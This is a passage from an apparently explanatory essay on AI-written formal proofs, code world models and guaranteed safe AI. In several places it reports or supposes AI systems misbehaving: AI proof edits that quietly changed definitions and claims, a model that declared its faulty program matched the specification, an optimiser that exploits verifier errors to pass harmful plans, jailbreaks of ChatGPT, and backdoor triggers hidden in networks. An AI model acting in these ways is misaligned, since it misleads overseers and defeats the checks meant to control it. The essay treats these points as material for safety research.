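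The agents produced nearly 1.3 million lines for xv6, about 190 for every line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. The xv6 figure includes a new verification framework and proofs about several small programs that run on the kernel. Length matters less, though, when an agent writes the proof and a computer checks it.

Maintenance also took less work. The researchers updated the proofs 26 times to keep up with changes to xv6. In the 25 cases they could measure, the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two instructions from a person. The slowest took 12.2 hours, partly because the kernel had gained a new check and its specification had to change too. Most of these changes were much smaller than the seL4 feature that took a person-year, but Donaldson thinks automatic proof repair could greatly weaken the old complaint that verified software is too hard to modify.

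Other projects report similar savings. A presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind the proof language, describes how Ilya Sergey verified a part of the programming language Move that prevents unsafe use of memory. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) is a researcher's account of proving part of a compiler correct. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes translating 1,276 textbook statements from one proof language to another, with a proof that each translation is right. AI models completed 97% of these without help, and most of the rest after people had solved six very hard ones.

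| Work | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| xv6 kernel, 6,657 lines | 102 days, two researchers | About 25 person-years for seL4, a different kernel of similar size |
| Move, 39,000 lines of proof | 27 working days | 5–6 months (estimate) |
| Compiler, 7,800 lines of proof | About 96 hours | Several months for a comparable proof |
| Textbook translation | About 2 person-days on the hardest statements | 2.75 person-years (estimate) |

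The figures in the last column are the least reliable. Two are estimates by people who were pleased with their results, which may have biased them, and the seL4 figure includes the work of inventing methods that later projects could reuse. The textbook figure also leaves out the time it took to build the software that ran the AI. But the savings are so large that they would remain even if the figures were corrected substantially.

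AI can also write the specifications a checker needs. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average of 28 minutes and $0.62 per program, and mentions that people once took five months to specify and verify one parser by hand. An average over test programs doesn't show how long the AI would take on that parser. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on whole software projects. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, satisfied 87.3% of the specifications. Most of those it failed needed long chains of supporting results, so performance on small programs may overstate what AI can do on large ones.

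### What people still have to do

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) says that AI has reduced the effort needed to produce proofs but not, by itself, the effort needed to trust them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to design the overall method and many of the specifications themselves. They typed about 160,000 words of instructions, roughly three times the length of their paper. Nobody has to read the proofs, but the final theorem depends on about 26,000 lines of definitions, most of them in an existing model of the processor. A mistake in those definitions could make the theorem true but irrelevant.

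*Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes how this can go wrong with a model of a physical system, a pair of tanks and their controller. The developers used ChatGPT to look for proofs. Isabelle, the proof checker, accepted every edit, but a comparison with the original outline showed that the edits had changed definitions, assumptions and claims, so the final proof was of something slightly different.

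One remedy is for people to write the trusted definitions by hand and use AI only for the proofs. The company Succinct recommended this after its own verification project. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the AI took no dishonest shortcuts, and that the team found most of the problems only after building a tool to make human review easier. This remedy suits a theorem with a few pages of definitions, but nearly everything in a world model is a definition, so the AI would have much less to do.

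Somebody also has to compare the model with reality. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on an emulator, many of them also on two other implementations of the processor, and found 35 discrepancies with their model of the computer. For example, they had modeled the disk as carrying out requests in order, but the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. The model was therefore unsound in the same way as the workshop arm's model when the brakes were worn, and no proof checker could have detected the error. They corrected the disk model and repaired the proofs.

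A computer can run tests like these in moments. For the workshop arm, an AI agent could probably redo the proof within minutes of a change to the braking range. The engineers would still need to measure the brakes under different loads and wait months or years to find out how quickly they wear.

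## Formal models written by AI systems

AI agents have already made proofs much easier to produce, and they may do the same for the world models that proofs depend on. If a language model can write a world model as an ordinary, readable program, called a code world model, better AI should produce better world models. That would greatly weaken Sutton's objection that built-in knowledge can't make use of more computation. So far, researchers have built code world models mainly to help AI agents plan, so most of the evidence is about how well the agents perform.

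### How a language model writes a world model

The language model starts with a description of the setting, such as the rules of a board game, and usually some records of what happened when an agent acted in it. It writes a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Test software then runs the program on the recorded steps and compares the predictions with the recorded outcomes. If a prediction is wrong or the program crashes, the language model gets the error message and revises the program. This continues until the program passes every test or the budget runs out. A planner then uses the program to look ahead.

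*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes having a language model write a simulation, which then runs without it, from asking the model to predict each outcome. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares the two approaches in a toy model of a software team. A planner using the written program took 0.03 seconds and scored 7.5, the same as with the true rules. With a language model predicting each step, the planner took 86 seconds and scored 0.0, while random actions scored 3.8. The slower planner looked two steps ahead instead of three, but that alone wouldn't explain why it did worse than random actions.

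An early system, *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), wrote Python programs to model simple grid worlds and needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning. Its programs had to fit what the agent had seen and also be optimistic about the rewards it could reach. Optimism encourages an agent to explore, but a model for safety proofs has to allow for bad outcomes that nobody has seen yet. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) used tree search to guide a language model in writing and repairing the program.

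Later systems handle chance. In *PoE-World* (2025), Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues combine hundreds of small programs, each of which covers one aspect of a video game. One might state that a player who touches a skull dies, and another how fast the player moves when someone presses "left". The combined model gives each possible next observation *o* a probability

*p*(*o*) ∝ *p*₁(*o*)^*θ*₁ × *p*₂(*o*)^*θ*₂ × …

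where *pᵢ* is the prediction of program *i* and *θᵢ* is a weight fitted to data. The system learned from less than a minute of recorded play, plus up to 3,000 steps of its own. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a notoriously hard Atari game, its agent collected the first key, which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning failed to do in 20 million steps. In *Pong* the agent lost by about 12 points on average, while the network eventually won by 17. The written model therefore did better when data was scarce, but in one of the two games a network with far more experience overtook it.

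Other researchers have tried settings that an agent can't fully observe or predict. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had language models write short probabilistic programs for partly hidden environments, including two in which real mobile robots searched for things. *One Life to Learn* (2025) gave an agent a single life to explore a hostile, random world. Its method beat a strong baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios.

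### Google DeepMind's ten games

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues tested the approach on ten two-player games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). They invented four of the games, so the language model could not have seen code for them in training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a program for each game from its written rules and the records of five matches. Software turned every recorded move into a test of the program. A tree search chose which version of the program to repair next, favouring versions that passed many tests or had few previous repair attempts.

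The resulting agent played against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves, and matched or beat it in nine of the ten games. In the five games without hidden information, the agent was also about as strong as one that planned with the true rules. This is good evidence that a language model can translate clear written rules into an accurate program.

Games with hidden information were harder. A planner for a card game has to consider which cards the opponent might hold, so Gemini also wrote an inference function. Given what one player has seen, this function proposes a complete history of the game, including the deal, that could have produced those observations. The test software runs the world model on that history and checks that the model reproduces what the player saw. In the "open deck" version, the training records included the hidden cards. The table shows how the programs performed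 on new games in that version.

| Game | Correct predictions by the world model | Proposed histories that fit what the player saw |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 98% | 100% |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% |
| Gin rummy | 75% | 54% |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 99% |
| Hand of War (new) | 98% | 94% |

The world model for gin rummy still failed tests after 500 calls to the language model. Lehrach and colleagues suspect the cause is the game's scoring, which has several stages that are hard to reconstruct from a few games. In the "closed deck" version, where the records showed only what one player could see, only 10% of the proposed histories for gin rummy fitted the records. The agent still did at least as well as Gemini at gin rummy, because Gemini was a very weak player. The agent lost to Gemini only at Hand of War, in the open-deck version, even though its world model for that game was 98%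 accurate.

The tests of the inference function are also too weak for a verifier. They check only that each proposed history is possible, so a function that always proposed the same possible hand would pass. To prove that a plan is safe, a verifier has to consider every hand the opponent could hold.

### A program that passed its tests and lost

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines what passing such tests establishes. It uses one of DeepMind's invented games, a small form of chess on a 5×5 board, with an extra rule. If neither side has captured the other's general after 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins. This rule decides about 2.5% of games when both players move at random, but about half when both use a competent planner.

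A program without the rule can pass every test drawn from random games. It was also correct on more than 98% of the positions its own planner searched. But an agent that planned with it scored 40.4% against an agent with the correct rules, counting draws as half a win. An agent with the correct rules scored 49.5% against another that had them. Aguilar Martín used a handwritten program in these matches to measure the effect of this one omission. Language models then wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules, and nine passed all their tests. Those nine scored 34.5%, probably because they had other faults too.

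The expected harm from relying on random tests is

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^*N*

Here the play cost is how much the omission lowers the agent's score, rarity is the share of random games in which the rule has an effect, and *N* is the number of random test games. Each test game misses the rule with probability 1 − rarity, so all *N* miss it with probability (1 − rarity)^*N*. With a play cost of 0.091 (49.5% minus 40.4%) and a rarity of 2.5%, 20 test games give

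0.091 × 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.055

and 200 give about 0.0006. So random testing works well for a rule that comes up in one game in 40. For a rule that comes up in one in 1,000, the danger after 200 games is still about 0.07.

The formula covers a single rule, but a model of a workshop or hospital might need hundreds. Suppose it needs 100 independent rules, each of which comes up in 2.5% of tests. After 200 tests, the chance of having missed a particular rule is only 0.6%, but the chance of having missed at least one is about 47%. A missing rule may also do much more harm than in a board game, where nine percentage points hardly matter. For example, a model that lacks one fact about a brake could lead to somebody's death.

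### Why more examples did not recover the rule

If the rule never comes up in the sample, a program with the rule and one without it make identical predictions about the sample. No learner, however capable, can tell from the data which program is right.

Surprisingly, the language models also failed when the rule did come up. Aguilar Martín had two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write 20 programs each, starting from 200 games and adding new ones at each round of corrections. All 40 programs left out the rule. The error messages had been cut short, so the models had not been given the correct results. After Aguilar Martín fixed this, the models still left out the rule in all 12 further attempts, though nine of the resulting programs were otherwise almost perfect.

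When the written rules included the extra rule, GPT-5.4 coded it correctly on the first attempt. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models were translating the rules they were given, not inferring new ones. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet considered the conflicting positions and decided that its program already matched the specification. This would be a serious fault in a safety model, because official descriptions of machines and workplaces are often incomplete. But only a few runs used models from other companies, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Aguilar Martín leaves open whether better models would find the rule.

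Testing on games between competent players exposed the error, because those games often reach the 100-move limit. In a second game, Beacon, each player has a hidden type, has to make eight correct moves to survive, and then guesses the other's type. Two random players both survive only once in 65,536 games. A handwritten program that made a mistake only in the final guess passed tests on 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 of its real games. Replacing just one of the 2,000 random test games with a game between competent players revealed the mistake.

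However, this method needs a trusted version of the game to generate the correct answers. For a physical system, the equivalent is to carry out the planner's most promising plans in the real world and observe the results, which may be what the safety proof was supposed to make unnecessary. Engineers could run these tests at low speed or with nobody in the room.

Small systems allow exhaustive checks. Aguilar Martín compared a program for noughts and crosses with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play. For larger games, random play can give a statistical bound: if a finished program passes *N* new random games, then with 95% confidence its errors would come up in at most about 3/*N* of such games. For Leduc poker, 8,000 games give a limit of 0.04%. But skilled players may reach a faulty position up to 6,561 times as often as random players.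 Multiplying the limit by this factor gives 2.4, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1.

### Robot arms and planning languages

Physical systems have no rulebook to translate. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) studies four simulated control tasks, including one with a two-jointed robot arm. Six earlier methods for writing code world models all got the arm wrong. Their programs moved the fingertip as if it were a free point, which can fit single steps fairly well. The correct law depends on the joint angles *α* and *β* and the lengths *l*₁ and *l*₂ of the two links:

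*x* = *l*₁ cos *α* + *l*₂ cos(*α* + *β*)
*y* = *l*₁ sin *α* + *l*₂ sin(*α* + *β*)

Bai and Xiong asked a language model for six programs based on different physical ideas, fitted the constants in each by numerical optimisation, and kept the program that best predicted five steps ahead. The strongest of the three language models they tested found the correct law every time, with link lengths within 3% of the true values. The other two found it only after first writing a list of standard mechanisms from mechanics and robotics. Stronger AI therefore produced better physical models, as supporters of AI-written models would hope.

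After further rounds of revision, a planner using these programs succeeded in 91.8% of attempts, compared with 96.2% using the real simulator. With only camera images, the system scored 87.6% and the best neural world model 85.8%. That lead is small, and the neural models used different planners. But on the hardest task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, the neural model scored 96% and the system 75.6%. Given the simulator's exact positions, the AI-written programs reached 92.3% on that task, but a program written by a person reached 96.4%.

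The programs also handled rare events poorly. The arm's elbow can bend only so far, and the recorded movements rarely reached that limit. Leaving out the limit barely changed a program's prediction error, but it let the planner choose angles the arm could not reach. When Bai and Xiong removed the limit from one program, its success rate fell to 82.8%, and when they added it to a nearly identical program, that program's rate rose to 100%. In another task, the agent touched a wall in only 21 of 892 recorded steps, and the revised programs still let it pass through the wall. Safety specifications tend to concern limits and collisions, and careful operators produce few records of them.

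Some researchers have language models write in a planning language, such as PDDL, which describes each action by its preconditions and effects. For the workshop arm, "pick up part" might require an empty gripper and a part within reach, and its effect would be that the arm holds the part. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a system called TheoryCoder, which uses PDDL for the outline of a plan and AI-written Python for the details. The survey notes that programs are easier to verify than neural networks, but that each program covers only one environment.

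A model written in code can still be unsound. A deterministic program for the workshop arm would predict a single stopping distance, but the proof needs a range that includes the worst case. The model in *PoE-World* comes closer because it tends to allow more futures than can happen. But Piriyakulkij and colleagues then add learned constraints that rule out some of these futures without proof that they are impossible.

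### What machine-checked mathematics shows

Mathematical results from autumn 2026 leave little doubt that AI can produce formal work in bulk. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes OpenAI's 6 October release of new results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the 722 papers fall into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. An AI that can write research-level proofs in Lean can presumably also use it to formalize the mechanics of a robot arm.

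Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the given definitions and assumptions. In pure mathematics that is enough, because a theorem about prime numbers concerns whatever satisfies the definition of a prime number. But Lean can't check that a model of the workshop arm has the right braking range, so somebody would still have to measure the brakes.

This also makes wrong attempts more dangerous. The model evidently failed on most of its 4,000 problems, but those failures did little harm because a proof checker rejects faulty proofs no matter how many an AI submits. Testing is the only filter for world models, so if an AI writes 4,000 of them, some of those that pass will have rare errors the tests missed.

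Automated proof can still help people find errors in a model. An AI could derive hundreds of consequences from a model of a pump, such as the highest pressure it can produce with a valve closed, and engineers could measure the most important ones. A wrong prediction would show that the model is wrong, while correct predictions would support the model but not prove it sound, however many there were.

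### Can people audit models of this size?

Dalrymple and colleagues thought that programs written by language models could reach level 3 on their scale if human experts audited them in full. The program for the two-jointed arm is about 20 lines long, and an engineer could check it quickly. Piriyakulkij and colleagues report programs of more than 4,000 lines for a single video game. An expert who checks 100 lines an hour would need at least a working week to audit one. At the same rate, a model of a million lines, about the size of a large climate model, would take one person 10,000 hours, or more than five years. A team could do it in a few months, but AI agents could rewrite the model many times during the audit.

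An auditor could also read every line of a model and miss what was left out. Every line was correct in the chess program that lacked its extra rule and in the arm program that lacked its elbow limit. To catch such omissions, an auditor has to know what the model should contain. Readable code has an advantage over network weights here, because a roboticist reading it would probably ask about joint limits, but the roboticist might not know about an unusual feature of this particular arm. Models like the one in *PoE-World* are also hard to audit because their predictions depend on how hundreds of small programs combine. Each program is easy to read, but an auditor could approve them all and still not know what the whole model predicts.

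AI can do some of the auditing. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check AI-written games without a trusted version for comparison. Software plays 100 random games to look for contradictions, such as an unfinished game with no legal moves. Another language model reads the rules and writes about five short scenarios that the program must handle correctly. These checks catch many coding mistakes, but if the written rules omit something, the scenarios probably will too. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, models from three different companies all left out the same rule, so checking with another company's model might not have helped.

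It might be more useful to have several AI systems write models from different sources, such as the manual, the maintenance records and interviews with operators, and then have a computer search for situations where their predictions differ. People could then settle only those cases by measurement. They would have far less to read but would still miss anything that all the sources left out. Researchers could test how well either kind of audit works by removing known rules from AI-written models and counting how many the auditors notice are missing.

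## How good a model does a safety proof need?

Whether people or AI systems write a world model, somebody has to decide when it is good enough. A more accurate model usually improves task performance, and all of Sutton's evidence concerns task performance. The bitter lesson applies to safety proofs only if they need the same kind of accuracy. Supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI disagree about whether they do.

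### Does the model have to match the AI?

The two sides debated this on an online forum in 2024, after *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared. A critic thought it very likely unworkable to build a readable model that predicts the world as well as the AI it has to check, even with vast amounts of AI labour. The critic also thought it would not help much if the model left open possibilities it couldn't rule out. For example, code may contain a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's makers don't know about. A model that can't distinguish flawed code from safe code has to reject both, so the AI could never run any code. The critic thought telling them apart probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

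Joar Skalse, who shares first authorship of the paper with Dalrymple, replied that the model only has to predict the variables in the safety specification, and only for outputs the AI might produce. The critic doubted that this made the task easier, because those variables can depend on anything else in the world. By analogy, a program that predicts the text of scientific papers without their capital letters needs to understand the science as well as one that also predicts the capitals.

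Skalse answered that how good the model must be depends on the specification. People might want to prove that an AI never copies itself to another computer, or never tampers with a particular sensor, and neither proof obviously needs a model of the economy. The critic accepted this but said that ordinary software analysis can already check some such properties, so a specially built world model matters only if it would succeed in useful cases where existing tools fail. The critic doubted that even a perfectly readable model as smart as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would provide any such cases. Skalse agreed that it would be little use for safety proofs, because its abilities were "wide but shallow" and a proof usually needs narrow but deep ones. Skalse's own example was a model of the human body that could prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, which nobody can build yet.

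Skalse also argued that a learned model can be easier to trust than a learned policy, because learning the rules of chess is much easier than learning to play well. Suppose people want to know whether an opponent can beat a chess program within *n* moves. They could play many games against it, but they might never think of the winning strategy. Or they could train a network to predict the rules, estimate how often it is wrong, and have a verifier check every line of play within that model. A setting with 10 states and 3 actions in each has 30 state-action pairs to model but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible policies, and a verifier can use one well-tested model to check them all. Skalse admitted that the chess program might exploit the model's errors. This is a serious problem, since attackers easily provoked illegal moves from networks that were right more than 99% of the time.

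A learned model raises another difficulty if the specification mentions harm. Skalse suggested training a network to directly predict the variables that define harm. The critic replied that people can label only the cases they understand, and that the network might be wrong about the cases they don't understand, where they most need its predictions.

### A cipher, a bridge and a program

Cryptography gives the clearest example of a proof that does not need a model as intelligent as the AI. In the simplest perfect cipher, the sender and receiver share a secret string of random bits *k*, as long as the message *m*. The sender transmits

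*c* = *m* ⊕ *k*

where ⊕ flips each bit of *m* for which the matching bit of *k* is 1. For any intercepted *c* and any message of that length, exactly one key connects the two, and all keys are equally likely. The eavesdropper therefore learns nothing except the length of the message, however intelligent they are.

The proof still depends on its assumptions. If the sender uses the same key twice, the eavesdropper can compute *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂, which may reveal a lot about both messages. Someone could also persuade the receiver to read the message aloud. Most practical protocols also assume that certain calculations are too hard for anyone to carry out.

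Bridges show how much a simple theory can achieve in the physical world. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper understanding of engineering later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers can design a bridge for the maximum load it could face. If no lorry weighs more than 40 tonnes or is shorter than 10 metres, at most 11 can be even partly on a 100-metre lane, so the lane never has to carry more than 440 tonnes of lorries. Engineers don't need to predict the load on a given day, which a network trained on traffic records would do far better. The comparison with AI is imperfect because an AI system, unlike a bridge, might search for mistakes in its designer's calculations.

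The critic's best example is code that may hide a flaw. A reader of Kolly and Segerie's account had already asked whether a formal model would have to include every possible zero-day vulnerability. The reader also asked whether, if all software and hardware were verified instead, verified computers would cost about as much as ordinary ones.

In the design that Omohundro defends, the AI must supply a proof along with its code, and a simple checker rejects code without a valid proof. The checker therefore doesn't have to find hidden flaws, which the critic rightly says is hard and which no algorithm can do for every program. The AI could then run only code that it had proved safe. In 2024 this was nearly as restrictive as running no code, because verifying a small kernel had taken decades of labour. It is much less restrictive now that two researchers with AI agents have verified one in 102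 days. The proof covers only the flaws that the specification rules out, and it needs a correct description of the processor, but on this example developments since 2024 support Skalse's position.

### Soundness in a model with four states

Ammann, replying to critics of guaranteed safe AI, distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without giving an exact temperature. In formal methods, a model is sound if everything that follows from it is true, and complete if everything true follows from it. A safety proof needs only soundness. But the evidence for premise 1 of the objection, that learned models will be more accurate, is mostly that they have smaller average errors, which doesn't make them sound.

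A very inexact model can be sound. Suppose the workshop arm moves towards the marked zone in short bursts, each between 10 and 20 centimetres long. Its real distance from the zone could be any number, but the model has only four states: *far* (more than 40 centimetres away), *near* (more than 20 and up to 40), *edge* (up to 20) and *zone*. The command "go" has these possible results:

far → far or near
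near → near or edge
edge → edge or zone

The command "wait" changes nothing, and the only arrow into the zone starts at the edge. So a policy that goes when the arm is far or near and waits when it is at the edge can never bring the arm into the zone.

This conclusion holds for the real arm if every real movement has a matching arrow. Let *α*(*x*) be the model state that contains the real position *x*. The condition is

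if command *u* can move the real arm from *x* to *x′*, the model has an arrow for *u* from *α*(*x*) to *α*(*x′*)

This is a simplified form of what Dalrymple and colleagues call a sound abstraction. Every real sequence of movements then follows some path through the diagram, so if no path reaches the zone, the arm can't reach it either. If wear makes some bursts 25 centimetres long, the model becomes unsound, because it has no arrow from *near* to *zone*.

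The engineers could use more states or fewer. The table shows where the verifier would let the arm move in each case.

| States outside the zone | Where the arm may "go" |
|---|---|
| Every exact distance | More than 20 cm from the zone |
| Far, near and edge | More than 20 cm from the zone |
| Far, and a single state for 40 cm or less | More than 40 cm from the zone |
| A single state, "outside" | Nowhere |

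The model with three states outside the zone discards nearly all the information about the arm's position, but it permits exactly as much as the model with exact distances, because one of its boundaries lies at 20 centimetres, the only distance that matters for this specification. Merging two of the states puts another 20 centimetres off limits to the arm, and merging all three makes the guarantee vacuous.

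A model can thus be adequate for one purpose and useless for another. The diagram is enough to prove that the arm stays out of the zone, but not that it never drops a part. People can often replace a vague idea such as harm with something easier to define that normally correlates with it, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the correlation may fail once a capable system optimises for the substitute. A coarse model is therefore enough only if the simple specification still captures what people want when an AI optimises for it.

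### What caution rules out

Ammann's reply to Dickson's argument about DNA shows the same trade-off in biology. Ammann argues that researchers could prove a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body. They could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, modelling a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, to see whether any combination would let the virus in. This test would still need a sound model of how proteins interact. Ammann acknowledges that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and that the full scheme is too hard for current technology.

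Omohundro's version needs even less biology. A safety board approves a list of DNA sequences, and the synthesiser makes only those. Engineers then have to prove that the synthesiser keeps to the list, rather than prove anything about the human body, but nobody can make a new sequence until the board approves it.

Caution also limits the AI more when the builders are unsure which model is right. The critic on the forum asked how an AI could do anything if it had to satisfy a million candidate models at once. Skalse compared this to guessing the layout of a building chosen at random. Any particular floor plan may have a probability below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door. All the plausible models therefore agree if the specification depends only on whether there is a door. But they disagree about how quickly people can reach the door in a fire, so if the specification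 depends on that, the verifier has to assume the slowest time any of them predicts.

If nobody can make the model fully sound, the builders may settle for a probabilistic guarantee. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ described earlier falls to 37% over 1,000 steps but is still 99% over ten. Ammann argues that guarantees over short periods can still be valuable if the verifier has to approve the system again after each period, and the system otherwise shuts down or enters a safe mode. But dividing 1,000 steps into 100 periods of ten doesn't reduce the risk by itself, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is again about 37%. It helps only if the operators learn something at each renewal, such as that a prediction was wrong, and correct the model before the error causes harm.

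The bound is also pessimistic because it counts every model error as a violation. If only one error in a hundred led to harm, the chance of completing 1,000 steps safely would be about 99%. Engineers would need good evidence for that proportion before relying on it.

### Guards and backup controllers

Safety engineers often avoid modelling a complicated component by putting something simpler around it. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast two perspectives. Under the *trustworthiness* perspective, engineers seek assurance for the learned components themselves through careful training, testing and analysis. Under the *dependability* perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, engineers assume that this can't give strong assurance and rely on conventionally engineered guards, so the formal model only has to be good enough for the guard.

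Ammann describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which can be a neural network that nobody understands, normally runs the system, and a baseline controller does little except return it to safety. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the baseline controller could still recover the system after the advanced controller's next command. If not, the baseline controller takes over immediately.

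Suppose the workshop arm moves continuously, and its network issues a command every tenth of a second that can accelerate the arm by up to 2 metres per second squared. The baseline controller only brakes, at 4 metres per second squared or more. An arm moving at one metre per second can travel 11 centimetres before the next command and reach 1.2 metres per second. It then needs

1.2² / (2 × 4) = 0.18 metres

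to stop. At 29 centimetres or more from the zone, the monitor can therefore accept any command. Closer in, it has to check the particular command and may have to brake. The proof requires a limit on acceleration and another on braking, but no prediction of what the network will do, so it doesn't matter how intelligent the network is.

This works only if the system has a safe state to return to. An arm can stop, but nobody can take back advice that a person has already followed or a pathogen that has escaped from a laboratory.

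A simple guard can also be clumsy. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss automatic emergency braking, which uses a simple sensor such as radar and a model of how the car moves. Engineers can give strong assurance for it in limited conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. But the system may brake when there is no danger, or brake hard when slowing down earlier would have been enough, and either can cause a rear-end collision. They recommend adding a learned safety system that reacts earlier and more gently. This system doesn't need a safety proof, because its job is to reduce how often the emergency brakes are needed. They note that nuclear power stations have a similar arrangement, in which a limitation system tries to keep the plant within safe limits so that the shutdown system, which provides the guarantee, seldom has to act.

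Nor do engineers have to be certain that their analysis is right. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and they know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* is only about 50%. But suppose that, from analysing the design, they are 95% confident that it has no faults. If a faulty system would survive *n* hours with probability *x*, then after *n* hours without failure the chance of another 10*n* is

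(0.95 + 0.05*x*¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*)

which is at least 96% whatever *x* is. Bloomfield and Rushby propose testing long enough to cover the first year of use, and then using that year's record to support the next. They warn that this works only if the future resembles the past. The 95% also has to be justified, which engineers can do for a brake controller much more easily than for a model of a hospital.

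### Where scale could still win

AI systems that must prove their plans safe in such a model may still perform worse than systems that don't have to. Let *V* be the value of the best plan an AI can find, and *V*_M the value of the best plan it can prove safe in model *M*. Requiring a proof reduces the value of the AI's best plan by *V* − *V*_M. As AI systems get better at planning, *V* keeps rising, but *V*_M stops rising once they have found the best plan that is provably safe in *M*. Companies could then stop using the proofs, and the bitter lesson would apply even though every proof is correct.

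One reply is that *M* can improve too. An AI could identify and refine the details of the model that rule out the most valuable safe plans, much as the engineers could add a boundary at 20 centimetres. Another reply is that the unrestricted competitor may be illegal. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to be required to show that their systems are safe, as aircraft makers are. Such a law would protect guaranteed systems from domestic competition, but not from developers in countries without one.

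A guarantee might even be an advantage where operators would not otherwise let an AI act. Ammann considers electricity grids and supply chains good candidates because people understand them well. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates of guaranteed safe AI discuss closed, well-understood settings when they argue that it is feasible, but near-future AI in general when they argue that it is needed, although the two arguments often come from different people. The complaint is fair, and progress with power grids would not answer it. Hatfield-Dodds also calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, which is too strong for simple machines. Runtime monitoring would still be useful with a guarantee, though Hatfield-Dodds thinks otherwise, because every such guarantee depends on assumptions and monitoring lets operators find out when one fails.

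More computation also makes errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose the verifier wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, and harmful plans earn more because they cut corners. An AI that tries 1,000 of them has a

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of finding at least one that passes, if the errors are independent, and will prefer it because it earns more. It need not intend any harm, just as the optimiser that planned the fastest drone trajectory did not intend a crash. The ε in the earlier bound therefore isn't a fixed property of the model, because it also depends on how thoroughly the AI searches.

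An AI will find no such plans in a sound model, however long it searches. The more capable the AI, the more its overseers should prefer a coarse model that is sound to a precise one that is occasionally wrong. This is nearly the opposite of what Sutton recommends for the agent itself. But outside mathematics, nobody can be certain that a model is sound, so overseers would be wise to limit how many plans an AI may submit and to examine closely any that succeed in surprising ways.

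Finally, scale might make formal models unnecessary by improving the alternatives. Neural networks often rely on misleading patterns. Skalse mentions a network that was supposed to distinguish types of tank but learned to distinguish night from day. The critic expected such failures to disappear as AI systems become more capable. More computation also lets developers run more tests and train other AI systems to look for failures. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could even hide a trigger in a network so that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code.

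With a validated simulator, a million simulated copies of a system could complete a billion hours of operation in about six weeks, which would turn computation into evidence about rare failures. But the developers of RSS thought validating the simulator was as hard as validating the driver. The simulator is itself a world model, and it would have to be right about events that happen once in a billion hours. By contrast, the workshop engineers' model needs only correct limits on how hard the arm can accelerate and brake.
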